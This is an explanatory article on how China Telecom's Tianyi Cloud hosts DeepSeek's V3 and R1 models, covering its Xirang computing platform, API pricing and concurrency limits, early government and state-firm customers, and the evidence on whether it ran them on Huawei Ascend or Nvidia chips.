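# Tianyi Cloud (China Telecom Cloud) as a host of DeepSeek and other Chinese AI models

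## Tianyi Cloud before 2025 and how a cloud hosts a model

Tianyi Cloud is the cloud computing business of China Telecom, one of China's three big state-owned telephone and internet carriers. It is also called China Telecom Cloud, CTyun and State Cloud. Like Amazon Web Services or Alibaba Cloud, it rents out computing power, storage and software from large data centres, and it now also sells access to AI models. In February 2025 it began serving two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, V3 and R1, and said that the whole service ran on Chinese technology, including the chips. The claim about chips matters because the United States had been restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China for more than two years, and most Chinese AI developers had built their work on chips from the American company Nvidia.

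### A state carrier's cloud

China Telecom's shares trade in Hong Kong and Shanghai, but the state firmly controls the company. Its state-owned parent, China Telecom Group, held 63.90% of the shares on 30 September 2026, according to China Telecom's third-quarter report, *中国电信股份有限公司2026年第三季度报告* (2026). State-owned companies from Guangdong, Zhejiang, Jiangsu and Fujian provinces together held almost another 10%.

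China Telecom set up a cloud branch in 2012. Its engineers started with commercial software, moved to the foreign open-source system OpenStack, and at the end of 2021 announced a version they had rewritten themselves, according to *共铸国云 智领未来丨天翼展翅,铸强国之云* (2023), an article by the industry newspaper *People's Posts and Telecommunications News* on Tianyi Cloud's site. By July 2022 the business had become a company, Tianyi Cloud Technology, with outside shareholders. The brokerage Soochow Securities (2022) named four: China Electronics, China Electronics Technology Group, China Chengtong and China Reform Holdings. All four belong to the central government.

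Those investors joined as part of a policy to build a "national cloud", set by the State-owned Assets Supervision and Administration Commission (SASAC), which oversees the central government's companies. According to Tianyi Cloud's *大象转身,央国企需要一朵什么样的云?* (2023), SASAC pressed state firms from 2020 to move their computer systems to the cloud and sketched an arrangement in which one cloud run by central state enterprises would take the lead, with industry and private clouds alongside it. In July 2022 SASAC cited China Telecom's new shareholders as a step towards the national cloud.

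In practice, the label describes Tianyi Cloud's role and customers. Tianyi Cloud is known mainly for government work, though it also sells to private firms and competes with clouds run by the other two state carriers, China Mobile and China Unicom. By August 2021, it had built cloud platforms for 16 provincial governments, and the Postal Savings Bank of China ran its core transaction system on Tianyi Cloud's platform, according to Tianyi Cloud (2021).

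The national cloud also came with a demand for home-grown technology, and the operator's claims about meeting it were imprecise well before DeepSeek. In 2022 Tianyi Cloud's *共铸国云 智领未来丨自主可控,科技创新扛旗者* credited China Telecom with full independent control of everything from basic server hardware to the cloud operating system. A few months later the newspaper article, part of the same series, described the company as "gradually" reducing its dependence on foreign products. These claims cannot both be literally true, so the stock Chinese phrase "independent and controllable" evidently leaves room for some foreign parts.

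Tianyi Cloud's reported revenue rose from RMB27.9 billion in 2021 (Tianyi Cloud, 2022) to RMB113.9 billion in 2024 (China Telecom, *Announcement of Annual Results for the Year Ended 31 December 2024*). Growth slowed from 17.1% in 2024 to about 6% in 2025, when revenue reached RMB120.7 billion. China Telecom's *Announcement of Annual Results for the Year Ended 31 December 2025* cites the research firm IDC as ranking Tianyi Cloud second in China's market for basic public cloud infrastructure, meaning rented machines and storage. In the first half of 2026, cloud revenue was RMB61.8 billion, up 7.8% on a year earlier and nearly a quarter of China Telecom's operating revenue (China Telecom, *Announcement of Interim Results for the Six Months Ended 30 June 2026*, 2026).

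Only a small part of this money comes from AI. China Telecom separately reported RMB12.3 billion of "intelligent revenues" for 2025, which it defines as revenue from AI and AI computing services. That is about a tenth of the cloud figure.

### Xirang and its capacity

Tianyi Cloud runs its AI business through a platform called Xirang, named after the soil in Chinese myth that grows by itself. It launched Xirang in May 2022 as a "computing power distribution network", which sent work to whichever data centre had room. The platform has since grown to cover training and serving AI models. Its size is still explained by the original idea, since Xirang pools Tianyi Cloud's own machines with those of other companies and sells both as one service.

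A partner connects its data centre to Xirang through a software plug-in and a gateway. Xirang can then schedule jobs across different owners, regions and chip designs, and the partner's capacity goes on sale alongside Tianyi Cloud's own, as Tianyi Cloud (2025) explained in a post for the 2025 Mobile World Congress. This is convenient for customers, who need not care whose machine does the work. The chips in Tianyi Cloud's own data centres are therefore only part of what Xirang sells.

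Tianyi Cloud's own machines include two centres, in Beijing and Shanghai, each with 10,000 accelerators (chips built for the arithmetic of AI models, often called "cards"). Each centre works as a single liquid-cooled cluster, so all its cards can train one very large model together. In a post of 26 February 2025, Tianyi Cloud (2025) described both centres as domestically built and said that 50 partners had connected a further 27 EFLOPS to Xirang. The next day, Tianyi Cloud's *“云” 启新程* (2025) put the company's own AI capacity at 22 EFLOPS.

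China Telecom's *Interim Report 2025* (2025) defines one EFLOPS as 10<sup>18</sup>, or a billion billion, floating-point operations a second, but it does not specify the numerical precision. A computer can store each number in 32 bits, 16 bits, 8 bits or fewer. Shorter numbers are less exact but quicker to process, and a chip that supports them typically doubles its speed each time the length halves. If a card peaks at 300 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers, 22 EFLOPS requires about 73,000 cards. If the same card reaches 600 trillion with 8-bit numbers, about 37,000 are enough. A hardware estimate based on a total without a stated precision can therefore be off by a factor of two or more, and comparing such a total with another company's is close to guesswork. The totals are also normally peak rates, which real work seldom reaches.

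The series is more useful as a record of growth, provided the company has kept counting in the same way.

| Date | Own (EFLOPS) | Partners' (EFLOPS) | Total (EFLOPS) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | 22 | 27 | 49 | Tianyi Cloud |
| March 2025 | not split | not split | 62 | China Telecom, 2024 results |
| Mid-2025 | not split | not split | 77 | China Telecom, interim report |
| End of 2025 | 46 | about 45 | 91 | China Telecom, 2025 results |
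| Mid-2026 | 70.8 | about 48 | 118.8 | China Telecom, interim results |

The total rose by 13 EFLOPS within weeks in early 2025, yet Tianyi Cloud (2025) still counted 50 partners on 2 April. Either Tianyi Cloud and its existing partners switched on a lot of hardware at once, or the counting method changed. The split for the end of 2025 relies on China Telecom's *2025 Sustainability (ESG) Report*, which lists 46 EFLOPS of "self-owned" power and 91 of "accessed" power as if they were separate amounts. The 91 almost certainly includes the 46, because the annual results give 91 as the combined figure, and a sum of 137 would exceed the total that the company reported six months later.

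By these figures, Tianyi Cloud's own capacity more than tripled in under a year and a half, while its partners' grew by less than 80%. Partners supplied over half of the pool in February 2025 and about 40% by mid-2026. Higher spending on the computing network explains the shift. Wan (2026) reported for China National Radio, in *中国电信发布三季报*, that this spending nearly doubled in the first half of 2026 and made up 48% of the carrier's capital expenditure. By then China Telecom had four clusters of 10,000 cards, and an upgraded Xirang 2.0 could manage more than 20 types of chip.

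### What happens to a request

Tianyi Cloud can sell access to DeepSeek's models because DeepSeek publishes their weights. Weights, or parameters, are the numbers that a model learns in training, and they encode its abilities. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run an open-weight model without sending any data to the company that made it. A cloud provider that does this and charges for access is selling "model-as-a-service".

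Services of this kind work much the same way everywhere. Suppose a programmer in a city government wants a summary of a long complaint. Her software sends the text to the cloud's address with the name of the model and an API key, a secret string that identifies her account. The request first reaches a gateway, a server in front of the expensive machines that run the model. The gateway checks that the key is valid, that the account has credit and that she has not exceeded her per-minute request limit. If so, it passes the request to a group of servers that already hold the model in memory.

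There the request waits in a queue, usually for a fraction of a second but much longer when the service is busy. The scheduling software groups several customers' requests into a batch, because an accelerator handling one request at a time leaves most of its computing capacity unused. It also splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

Running the trained model to get an answer is called inference, and it has two stages. The accelerators first process all the tokens of the complaint together and keep the intermediate results in memory. Then they produce the summary one token at a time, each depending on all those before it. This second stage is slow because the accelerators must fetch the model's weights from memory at each step, which is one reason clouds often charge more for output than for input. The cloud sends each token to the programmer's screen as it is produced.

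Finally the billing system counts. If the price were 2 yuan per million input tokens and 8 yuan per million output tokens, a complaint of 3,000 tokens and a summary of 500 would cost

(3,000 × 2 + 500 × 8) ÷ 1,000,000 = 0.01 yuan,

or one fen. Clouds make money from this only in enormous volume.

DeepSeek takes no part in the hosting. The host chooses the version of the model, the chips and the numerical precision, and the customer's text passes through the host's machines. The programmer sees only a model name and an answer, and has no simple way to tell which chip produced the answer.

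### The size of DeepSeek's models

DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, and R1, which DeepSeek trained from it to reason at length before answering, is the same size. At 8 bits, or one byte, per parameter, the weights take up 671 gigabytes, which requires at least 11 cards with 64 gigabytes of memory each. At 16 bits, the minimum is 21 cards. In practice a host needs more, because the intermediate results for each customer's text also take up memory. Hosts therefore care a good deal about quantisation, which means storing the weights with fewer bits to save memory, at some risk to the quality of the answers.

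V3 needs little computation for a model of its size because it is a mixture-of-experts model. Most of its layers contain many small sub-networks, called experts, and a routing step selects a handful of them for each token. As a result, V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters, about 5.5%, on a given token. A common rule of thumb is two operations per active parameter, so V3 needs roughly 74 billion operations per token, while a model that used all 671 billion parameters would need about 1,340 billion. All the experts still have to stay loaded in memory, because the next token may use different ones. A host of V3 needs a lot of memory and very fast links between cards, but comparatively little raw calculating speed, which is another reason to be cautious about EFLOPS figures.

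Customers who cannot afford such a machine often use a distilled model, a smaller model trained on the outputs of a larger one. DeepSeek released six with R1, ranging from 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters, by training existing open-weight models from Alibaba and Meta on text generated by R1. The smaller ones run on a single card. All six carry the DeepSeek-R1 name but are much weaker than R1 itself, so a company that says it "runs DeepSeek" can be using anything from one ordinary server to a large cluster. Chinese vendors began calling the original 671-billion-parameter model the "full-blooded" version, and Tianyi Cloud used the phrase for the R1 it installed for Dongguan's city government.

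### Chips, and a claim from 2024

The United States began to prohibit sales of advanced chips to Chinese firms in 2022 and later extended the rules to more chips and to the equipment for making them. Chinese companies could still buy weaker Nvidia chips designed to comply, use chips they already had, or turn to domestic suppliers, mainly Huawei, which makes Ascend accelerators. Domestic supply was tight, and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, ordered more than 100,000 Ascend chips in 2024 but had received fewer than 30,000 by July, according to a Reuters report summarised in Silicon UK's *China Telecom Trains 1 Trillion-Parameter AI Model Using Domestic Chips*.

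China Telecom's AI institute said in 2024 that it had trained two large language models entirely on domestic chips, using tens of thousands of them. One was TeleChat2-115B, an open model with more than 100 billion parameters, and the other was an unnamed model with 1 trillion. The institute said this showed "total self-sufficiency in domestic LLM training". It did not say who made the chips, though China Telecom had earlier said that it was using Huawei's Ascend chips.

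The claim is plausible, and it makes the later one about DeepSeek easier to believe, because training a model of that size demands more of the hardware than serving one. Thousands of chips must stay synchronized for weeks, and ByteDance was already using Ascend chips for inference when it was still only planning to train on them. But the institute was describing its own models. A public cloud has many customers whose software is written for Nvidia chips, so it has reason to keep foreign chips as well as Chinese ones. In March 2025, a month after the DeepSeek launch, Tianyi Cloud was still advertising both Chinese and foreign accelerators.

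## Tianyi Cloud's DeepSeek service in 2025

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, and it had more than 100 million users within seven days, according to *DeepSeek R1 来了，点亮数据中心行业新机遇* (Wang and Zhang, 2025), a commentary for S&P's ratings business in China. Heavy traffic and cyberattacks on DeepSeek's servers often left users with slow replies or error messages, according to *天翼AI云电脑×DeepSeek,开箱即用,不再等待!* (Tianyi Cloud, 2025), an advertisement for Tianyi Cloud's own alternative. Anyone could download R1's weights, so cloud companies hurried to serve the customers that DeepSeek could not.

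### The launch and the claim to be first

Huawei's cloud business was among the quickest to offer DeepSeek's models. On 1 February, during the Lunar New Year holiday, it announced it was offering V3 and R1 on its Ascend hardware with SiliconFlow, a Beijing start-up that hosts AI models (Jiang, *Huawei cloud unit powers DeepSeek models in China's bid for AI autonomy*). Baidu and Alibaba made their own announcements on 3 February (Pandaily, *Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent and Other Platforms Launch DeepSeek*).

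Tianyi Cloud launched its service at about the same time, but the exact day is uncertain. Sbeglia Nin's *Chinese telcos quickly integrate DeepSeek into their infrastructure* dates the launch only to early February and puts China Telecom ahead of the other two state carriers. The service had launched by Saturday 8 February, when Tianyi Cloud's staff demonstrated it in a live broadcast. Cao's *China's 3 big telecoms operators rush to integrate DeepSeek models* reports that the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology announced the same day that all three carriers had integrated DeepSeek's models.

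Later that month Tianyi Cloud called itself the first "carrier-grade cloud platform" in China to provide DeepSeek inference on a fully domestic stack, with Chinese chips, software and model. The Chinese term for "carrier-grade", 运营商级, can describe equipment reliable enough for a telephone network, or it can simply mean that a telephone carrier runs the cloud. *China's Big Three Telecom Operators Integrate DeepSeek* (Lin, 2025), in the state newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*, used the second meaning, describing Tianyi Cloud as the first domestic "operator" with such a service.

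If the claim is about carriers, only three companies could have been first, and Tianyi Cloud probably was. The claim is hard to defend for Chinese clouds in general, because Huawei Cloud had both models on Ascend by 1 February. Huawei and SiliconFlow did not name the exact chips, so outsiders cannot compare the two systems part by part, but Ascend is Huawei's own technology. In a post about its work for the city of Dongguan, *按下政务服务“加速键”,天翼云×DeepSeek赋能东莞智慧政务建设* (2025), Tianyi Cloud more modestly called itself one of the earliest cloud providers in China to support R1, which fits the dates better.

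### Five ways to get DeepSeek

Within a few weeks, Tianyi Cloud was using the DeepSeek name for very different products. Some gave customers the full 671-billion-parameter model, and others gave them a model about a hundredth of that size. The products also differed in who ran the hardware and where the customer's text was sent.

| Product | Model | Who runs the machine | Where the customer's text goes |
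|---|---|---|---|
| API | Full R1 and V3; distilled models with 70 and 32 billion parameters | Tianyi Cloud, for many customers at once | Through the host's machines |
| Rented server with a ready-made image | Distilled R1 with 7 billion parameters | The customer, on hardware in Tianyi Cloud's data centre | The rented server |
| Cloud desktop | Size not stated | Tianyi Cloud | Tianyi Cloud's storage |
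| Download from the Modelers community | Full R1 and V3, and all the distilled models | Whoever downloads the weights | Wherever that person runs the model |
| Appliance | R1 and V3 series | The customer, on its own premises | The customer's premises |

Tianyi Cloud made its pay-per-token API compatible with OpenAI's format, so programmers could switch software written for OpenAI's models by changing the address, the key and the model's name. It recommended R1 for difficult work such as scientific research or financial modelling, and V3 for customer service and other jobs that need a quick reply. At the February presentation, Tianyi Cloud's staff showed R1 running with web search. They also said that the full R1 came in a "domestic" and a "mainstream" version, which is directly relevant to the claim about chips.

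Customers of the API could not easily check how closely the hosted model matched DeepSeek's original. Even a "full-blooded" model can be quantised. Tianyi Cloud's August 2025 manual listed quantisation among the techniques used to speed up models such as DeepSeek's and Alibaba's Qwen, but did not give the precision of each model on sale.

The rented server is the product most likely to mislead a buyer. Its preinstalled software includes the 7-billion-parameter model, Ollama to run it and a chat page called Open WebUI. In Tianyi Cloud's *天翼云“国家队”出手,让DeepSeek服务器不再繁忙!* (2025), a product manager promised that the server would end worries about token limits and data leaks, and the company recommended it to state-owned firms. The customer does have the machine to itself and pays nothing per token. But the included model has about 1% of R1's parameters, so a buyer would not get the R1 results reported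 in the news. Tianyi Cloud also owns the hardware and controls the building, which limits the customer's control of its data.

On 18 February the company added a cheaper option for developers and students, a rented machine at a promotional price of 1.69 yuan an hour. According to Tianyi Cloud's *天翼云“息壤”算力互联调度平台,打造DeepSeek深度应用新体验* (2025), customers could combine DeepSeek with Dify, a tool for building chatbots, or with AnythingLLM, which lets a model answer questions from a company's own documents. The company offered universities the same combination, according to its *天翼云息壤-科研助手×DeepSeek,开启科研加速度!* (2025). It promised that private documents would not leak, but the 1.69-yuan service matched customers with capacity from more than 50 partners, so customers concerned about where their documents were held would have had to ask whose data centre they were using.

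A cloud desktop is a computer that runs in a data centre and appears on the user's screen. New users of Tianyi Cloud's cloud desktop got DeepSeek as the default assistant, with nothing to install. They also had the least control, since Tianyi Cloud ran the model and stored their encrypted conversations in its own cloud.

Tianyi Cloud set up Modelers (魔乐), a website where developers could download DeepSeek's original weights to run on any machine with enough memory. They then needed nothing further from Tianyi Cloud, which would never see their questions or the model's answers.

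In late February Tianyi Cloud began selling an appliance, a server with the models already installed, to organisations that wanted to keep everything in-house. One version was for inference and another could also train models. Tianyi Cloud aimed the appliance at government, medicine, finance and research. On 30 March it announced that the Xirang appliance had passed three evaluations by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute. The evaluations covered its general functions and performance as an AI appliance, and did not compare how well different hosts ran DeepSeek.

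### Prices

By August 2025, Tianyi Cloud was charging these list prices for the API, in yuan per million tokens. The last column gives the cost of a request with 2,000 input tokens (a few pages of text) and 1,500 output tokens.

| Model | Input | Output | Cost of the request (yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4 | 16 | 0.032 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and its March update, V3-0324 | 2 | 8 | 0.016 |
| Distilled R1, 70 billion parameters | 4.1 | 4.1 | 0.014 |
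| Distilled R1, 32 billion parameters | 1.3 | 1.3 | 0.005 |

For R1 the sum is

(2,000 × 4 + 1,500 × 16) ÷ 1,000,000 = 0.032 yuan.

R1 costs twice as much per token as V3. Answering the same question usually costs more than twice as much with R1, because its written reasoning also counts as output and makes the reply longer.

Input to the distilled 70-billion-parameter model cost slightly more than input to R1, although R1 is almost ten times as large and much more capable. This is probably because R1 uses only 37 billion parameters for each token, while the distilled model uses all 70 billion. The distilled model was still cheaper for almost any ordinary request, because R1's output cost nearly four times as much. R1 was cheaper only when the input was more than 119 times as long as the output.

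Tianyi Cloud's website still listed the same prices for R1, V3 and the distilled models in the spring. They were not especially low. Jiang reported that SiliconFlow charged the same 4 and 16 yuan for R1 in early February and offered V3 at a discounted 1 yuan for input and 2 yuan for output. At that discount, the V3 request in the table would have cost 0.005 yuan, less than a third of Tianyi Cloud's price.

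New and existing customers could try each DeepSeek model with 25 million free tokens, valid for two weeks from first use. Most other models came with 1 million. The DeepSeek allowance was enough for about 7,100 requests of the size in the table, worth about 229 yuan on R1. When it ran out, calls failed until the customer opened the paid service. Tianyi Cloud billed paying customers every hour and told them to keep more than 100 yuan in their accounts, enough for over 3,000 such requests to R1.

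### Busy servers

In the headline of its notice about the February presentation, Tianyi Cloud promised that DeepSeek's servers would be "no longer busy". Its API guide, written while the free offer was running, includes an entry on what to do when the servers are busy. The programmer receives error 429, the standard web code for too many requests, with the label DEEP_SEEK_MODEL_CONCURRENCY_LIMIT.

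Concurrency is the number of requests a service handles at once. Many services return a 429 error when a customer has used up a personal quota, but Tianyi Cloud said its limit depended only on its machines' capacity, not on the individual user or their remaining tokens. All customers shared a fixed number of places on the DeepSeek models. Once those were full, the next request failed, even if it was that customer's first of the day. Tianyi Cloud advised customers to wait a while or have their software retry automatically.

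A limit on simultaneous requests allows fewer requests through when a model takes a long time to answer. The number of requests a service can accept each second is its concurrency divided by the average time per request. With a limit of 200, for example, a service can accept 20 new requests a second if each answer takes 10 seconds, but only 5 if each takes 40 seconds. R1's long answers could therefore use up the limit and block people who wanted a quick reply from V3. Tianyi Cloud did not publish its limit, so outsiders cannot work out how many customers the service could handle.

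Each model also had limits on requests per minute and tokens per minute, which the company listed on the model's page. In its August manual, Tianyi Cloud described concurrency as another limit that varied by model, so it may have dropped the shared pool by then.

Tianyi Cloud's shared service had a limit, as all shared services do. The promise in the headline was unusual, because no host with a fixed number of machines could keep it when demand surged. Customers who needed guaranteed capacity could run DeepSeek on a dedicated node, a server reserved for them alone. They paid for it by the hour or month, whether they used it or not.

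### Independent tests

The API's speed and reliability in practice are harder to establish. SuperCLUE, which benchmarks Chinese and foreign language models, tested R1 on a range of outside hosts in early 2025. According to Finadium's *ChinAI*, a summary of that work, the foreign platforms Perplexity, together.ai and Poe did better than the Chinese platforms SiliconFlow and Luchen. It is unclear whether SuperCLUE included Tianyi Cloud.

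Volcano Engine's *Which Cloud Platform Delivers the Fastest DeepSeek‑R1 API?* summarizes several other tests. They measured accuracy on competition mathematics problems, the delay before the first token, tokens per second and stability under load. The mathematics problems helped check whether a host was running the original R1, because a smaller or badly compressed model would get more of them wrong. The ranking calls for some caution because Volcano Engine is ByteDance's cloud business and came first in its own digest. It is also unclear whether these tests included Tianyi Cloud. The remaining performance figures are those Tianyi Cloud itself published about its customers.

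### The first customers

By the end of February 2025, Tianyi Cloud had named two state-owned companies and two local governments that it had helped to install DeepSeek.

The biggest was Sinopec, the state oil company. It had an "urgent" need to run DeepSeek on domestic hardware, and Tianyi Cloud and its partners formed a team that installed the full R1. In another post, Tianyi Cloud described the work as a validation test in which Sinopec tried DeepSeek on both imported and domestic hardware. Tianyi Cloud also reported that its software had nearly doubled inference efficiency and cut computing costs by 50%. These figures probably describe the same result, because a machine that produces twice as many tokens in an hour makes each token at half the cost. Tianyi Cloud did not report what it had compared the new speed with, how many Sinopec employees used the model, or what they used it for.

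China Railway Materials, which supplies railway and construction projects, used DeepSeek for an assistant that answers suppliers' questions. Tianyi Cloud helped build it on the supply-chain platform of China Railway Construction, a large state-owned builder. Tianyi Cloud reported that the assistant was more than 90% accurate in recognising, analysing and responding to questions, but did not say how many questions it had tested, who had marked the answers or how large the model was. A smaller model could be adequate for routine questions about procurement.

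Tianyi Cloud gave the most detail about its project in Dongguan, a manufacturing city in Guangdong province. The city's government services and data bureau installed the full R1 as a private deployment to keep official data inside the government's own system. China Telecom's local branch and the company Dongguan Digital Group also worked on the project. Tianyi Cloud said that quantisation and other improvements had made the model four times as fast as the "original version" and cut the cost of deployment by 75%. As at Sinopec, the saving follows from the speed, since four times the speed means a quarter of the cost. Tianyi Cloud also claimed response times of around a hundred milliseconds. That can only be the wait for the first words, because R1 takes far longer to write out its reasoning and a complete answer.

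Much of what Tianyi Cloud listed as Dongguan's results had not happened yet. Yuezhengyi, the city officials' office platform, was to be connected to DeepSeek "later", and only then would the model help with the 12345 public hotline, customer service and staff training. The company also described the model advising on traffic, emergencies and pollution through the city's data system, but gave no example of a decision it had informed.

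The other local government was that of Horgos, a small city on Xinjiang's border with Kazakhstan. It added DeepSeek to a website where businesses look up policies, apply for permits and send in requests. Tianyi Cloud promised businesses answers within seconds but published no measurements.

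## Which chips ran the models

Tianyi Cloud ran DeepSeek's models on Huawei chips, but it also sold them on Nvidia chips. In February 2025 it said that it had put a fully domestic DeepSeek inference service into operation. Its own manuals and price lists support that claim if it means only that such a service existed, but contradict it if it means that every DeepSeek model on Tianyi Cloud ran on Chinese chips.

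### Huawei and Nvidia in one catalogue

The best evidence for the claim is the list of API models in Tianyi Cloud's August 2025 manual. The list has two entries for R1 and one for V3, all labeled 昇腾版 ("Ascend edition"), and no other entries for the original R1 or V3. If the labels were accurate, a customer who called either model that summer was using Huawei chips.

The distilled models and the updates V3-0324 and R1-0528 have no chip label. That does not mean they ran on Nvidia hardware. Huawei's inference software could run both updates by July 2026, according to the MindIE-LLM list of supported models.

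The first evidence of Nvidia chips is the "mainstream" version of R1 that Tianyi Cloud offered alongside the domestic version in February 2025. The company did not name the chips behind it, but they were presumably foreign, since the other version was labelled "domestic", and Nvidia was by far the main foreign supplier. A month later, Tianyi Cloud advertised foreign accelerators and an all-Chinese combination of model, computing power and cloud in the same post.

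By August the API list no longer included the "mainstream" R1, but the manual still listed servers for rent with eight Nvidia H800s, a chip designed for China after the first US export rules. The product codes begin with DO for the Huawei servers and FO for the H800 server, which look like abbreviations of "domestic" and "foreign".

The manual also explains how to get DeepSeek on a dedicated node. These nodes used the H20, the weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China after the rules tightened. Customers bought a node and then asked Tianyi Cloud's staff to install the model. This is the clearest evidence against the broad claim, because Tianyi Cloud was deliberately selling a DeepSeek service that ran on Nvidia chips. The company described the H20s as third-party computing power connected through Xirang, so a partner probably owned them. Tianyi Cloud could still say that its own DeepSeek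 machines were Chinese, but it was the company selling the H20 service to customers.

### Fitting R1 into memory

A server with eight 64 GB Ascend 910B cards has 512 GB of accelerator memory. R1's weights take up 671 GB at 8 bits and 1,342 GB at 16 bits, so they don't fit on one server at either precision. The table shows the minimum number of eight-card servers needed to hold the weights alone.

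| Card | Memory per server | Servers at 8 bits | Servers at 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910B | 512 GB | 2 | 3 |
| Nvidia H800 | 640 GB | 2 | 3 |
| Nvidia H20 (96 GB version) | 768 GB | 1 | 2 |

The H20 row uses the commonly quoted figure of 96 GB per card, since Tianyi Cloud's manual gives none.

In practice, hosts need more than the minimum. Tianyi Cloud's deployment guide for Ascend requires at least two servers for the 8-bit version and four for the 16-bit version. Running the 16-bit version on three servers would leave only about 194 GB, or 8 GB per card, for customers' text and intermediate results, and engineers generally find it easier to divide a model among 16 or 32 cards than among 24. The open-source project vLLM-Ascend also specifies two servers for the 8-bit R1.

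An eight-card H20 server, by contrast, can hold the 8-bit R1 with about 97 GB to spare. That may be why Tianyi Cloud chose the H20 for dedicated nodes. A customer could rent one server, and Tianyi Cloud's staff would not have to split the model across several. The H20 is slow at calculation for a modern Nvidia chip, but this matters less for generating text, where memory speed is usually the limit. The company gave no reason for its choice, so this explanation is an inference, and H20s may just have been what its partners had available.

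### Converting the model

DeepSeek published R1's weights in FP8, an 8-bit floating-point format. Like scientific notation, it stores a few significant digits and an exponent, so it can represent both very small and fairly large numbers. Huawei's 910 series cannot calculate in FP8 directly. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin et al., 2025) lists the formats of a newer 910 chip as FP16 and BF16, both 16-bit floating-point formats, and INT8, which stores whole numbers in 8 bits.

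Engineers following Tianyi Cloud's guide therefore convert the weights from FP8 to BF16, which loses almost no information but doubles the size of the files. The converted model can run on four servers. To run it on two, engineers must also quantise it to W8A8, a format in which both the weights and the activations (the values that pass between the model's layers) are 8-bit integers.

Quantisation to integers works by choosing a scale *s* for a group of numbers, dividing each number by *s* and rounding:

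*q* = round(*w* ÷ *s*), so that *w* ≈ *s* × *q*.

One unusually large weight makes the others in its group much less exact. Suppose the largest weight in a group is 0.635 and the integers run from −127 to 127. The scale is then 0.005, and a weight of 0.1234 becomes the integer 25, which stands for 0.125. If the group also contains a weight of 6.35, the scale rises to 0.05, and 0.1234 becomes 2, which stands for 0.1.

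Much of the work of converting DeepSeek for Ascend goes into limiting this damage. Zuo and colleagues gave each output channel of a weight matrix its own scale and calculated a new scale for each token's activations. They also transformed the weights to spread out extreme values and kept the most sensitive operations in higher precision.

Engineers from Huawei and its partner SiliconFlow compared their INT8 version of R1 with DeepSeek's official API on 16 benchmarks. The INT8 version scored slightly lower on 11 and higher on five, and its largest shortfall was 0.73 percentage points. Careful conversion therefore reduced R1's accuracy very little on these tests. But the result applies to only one conversion, and Tianyi Cloud did not publish a similar comparison.

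Tianyi Cloud appears to have done at least the first step, converting V3 from FP8 to BF16. In an Ascend deployment guide on the community site the company set up, Modelers (2025) directed developers to an account called State_Cloud for a BF16 copy of V3. Nvidia chips that support FP8 can run V3 without that copy.

### Serving DeepSeek at scale on Ascend

A mixture-of-experts model spread across several chips needs a fast network as well as enough memory. R1 has 256 experts in each expert layer and routes each token to eight of them. If the experts are on different chips, each token's data has to travel to the right chips and back at every expert layer, so a slow network can leave expensive accelerators idle.

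Huawei built CloudMatrix384 to address this problem. It connects 384 Ascend 910 chips and 192 ordinary processors through a network that lets a chip exchange data with a chip in another server almost as quickly as with one in its own server. Each Ascend chip, usually called the 910C, contains two dies, or separate pieces of silicon. The 910C is newer than the 910B, which appears on Tianyi Cloud's price list.

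Zuo and colleagues spread R1's experts over 160 of these chips, with one expert on each of the 320 dies. Of these dies, 256 hold the distinct experts, 32 hold extra copies of heavily used experts, and 32 hold copies of the shared expert that processes every token. Each die therefore reads only one expert's weights in each layer and can apply them to many customers' tokens at once. To cut traffic, the chips convert each token's data from 16-bit to 8-bit values before sending it to the experts.

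The team used another 96 chips, in six groups, to process prompts. These chips passed their intermediate results to the 160 that generated answers. The team separated the two jobs because processing prompts depends more on computing speed, and because a long prompt can delay other customers' answers if the same chips do both. A shared cache kept results for text that customers send repeatedly, such as the earlier part of a conversation.

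With prompts of about 4,000 tokens, the generating chips reached these speeds:

| Requests handled at once, per chip | Time between tokens (ms) | Output tokens per second, per chip |
|---|---|---|
| 96 | 49.4 | 1,943 |
| 24 | 24.6 | 974 |
| 8 | 14.9 | 538 |

The last column is roughly the first divided by the second. A host can handle many slow conversations or a few fast ones, and handling many slow ones brings in more money per chip.

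DeepSeek's own H800s averaged 1,850 output tokens per second in normal operation, slightly less than the Ascend chips at their best. But in separate tests with larger batches, DeepSeek reached 2,325 on the H800, and the open-source software SGLang reached 2,172 on Nvidia's H100. The Ascend result also assumes that the system correctly guesses an extra token 70% of the time. The headline rate for reading prompts, 6,688 tokens per second, assumes that work is perfectly balanced across the experts. Without that assumption, the rate was 5,655.

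These results make a fully Chinese DeepSeek service technically credible, but they do not show how well Tianyi Cloud's service ran. The company listed several of the same methods in its manual, including splitting experts across chips, but gave no speeds. The two-server set-up in its guide also has 16 cards for the experts instead of 320 dies.

### Renting the hardware

The August manual gives these monthly list prices for a server with eight cards:

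| Server | Cluster | Yuan per month |
|---|---|---|
| 910B, air-cooled | Separate | 172,000 |
| 910B, air-cooled | Shared | 174,518 |
| 910B, liquid-cooled | Separate | 196,000 |
| 910B, liquid-cooled | Shared | 198,183 |
| H800 | Separate | 241,212 |

Customers could also rent 910B servers in a shared cluster by the hour, for 290.86 yuan with air cooling or 330.30 with liquid cooling. The monthly price equals 600 hours of rental, so paying monthly was cheaper for anyone who needed a server for more than 25 days. The manual has no hourly price for the H800.

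Two of the cheapest 910B servers, enough for the 8-bit R1, cost 344,000 yuan a month. Through the API, at 0.032 yuan for a request with 2,000 input and 1,500 output tokens, the same money would buy

344,000 ÷ 0.032 = 10.75 million requests a month.

To match that, the two servers would have to complete about four requests a second, day and night. Averaged over a 30-day month, each of the 16 cards would have to process about 520 prompt tokens and generate about 390 output tokens per second.

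CloudMatrix384 provides a rough check. The 910C has two dies and, at 128 GB, twice the 910B's memory, so suppose that a 910B works at half its speed. It would then generate about 970 tokens per second or read about 2,830. One request would take up

1,500 ÷ 970 + 2,000 ÷ 2,830 ≈ 2.25 seconds

of one card's time, and 16 cards could complete about seven requests a second. The customer would break even by keeping the servers about 58% busy around the clock.

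That is already difficult for an organisation whose staff work only during the day, and the estimate is generous because it assumes the speeds of a much larger system with a faster network. At half the assumed speed, the rented servers would cost more than the API even at full load. Private R1 servers were therefore mainly for customers that cared about control or guaranteed capacity, and few customers would have saved money by renting them.

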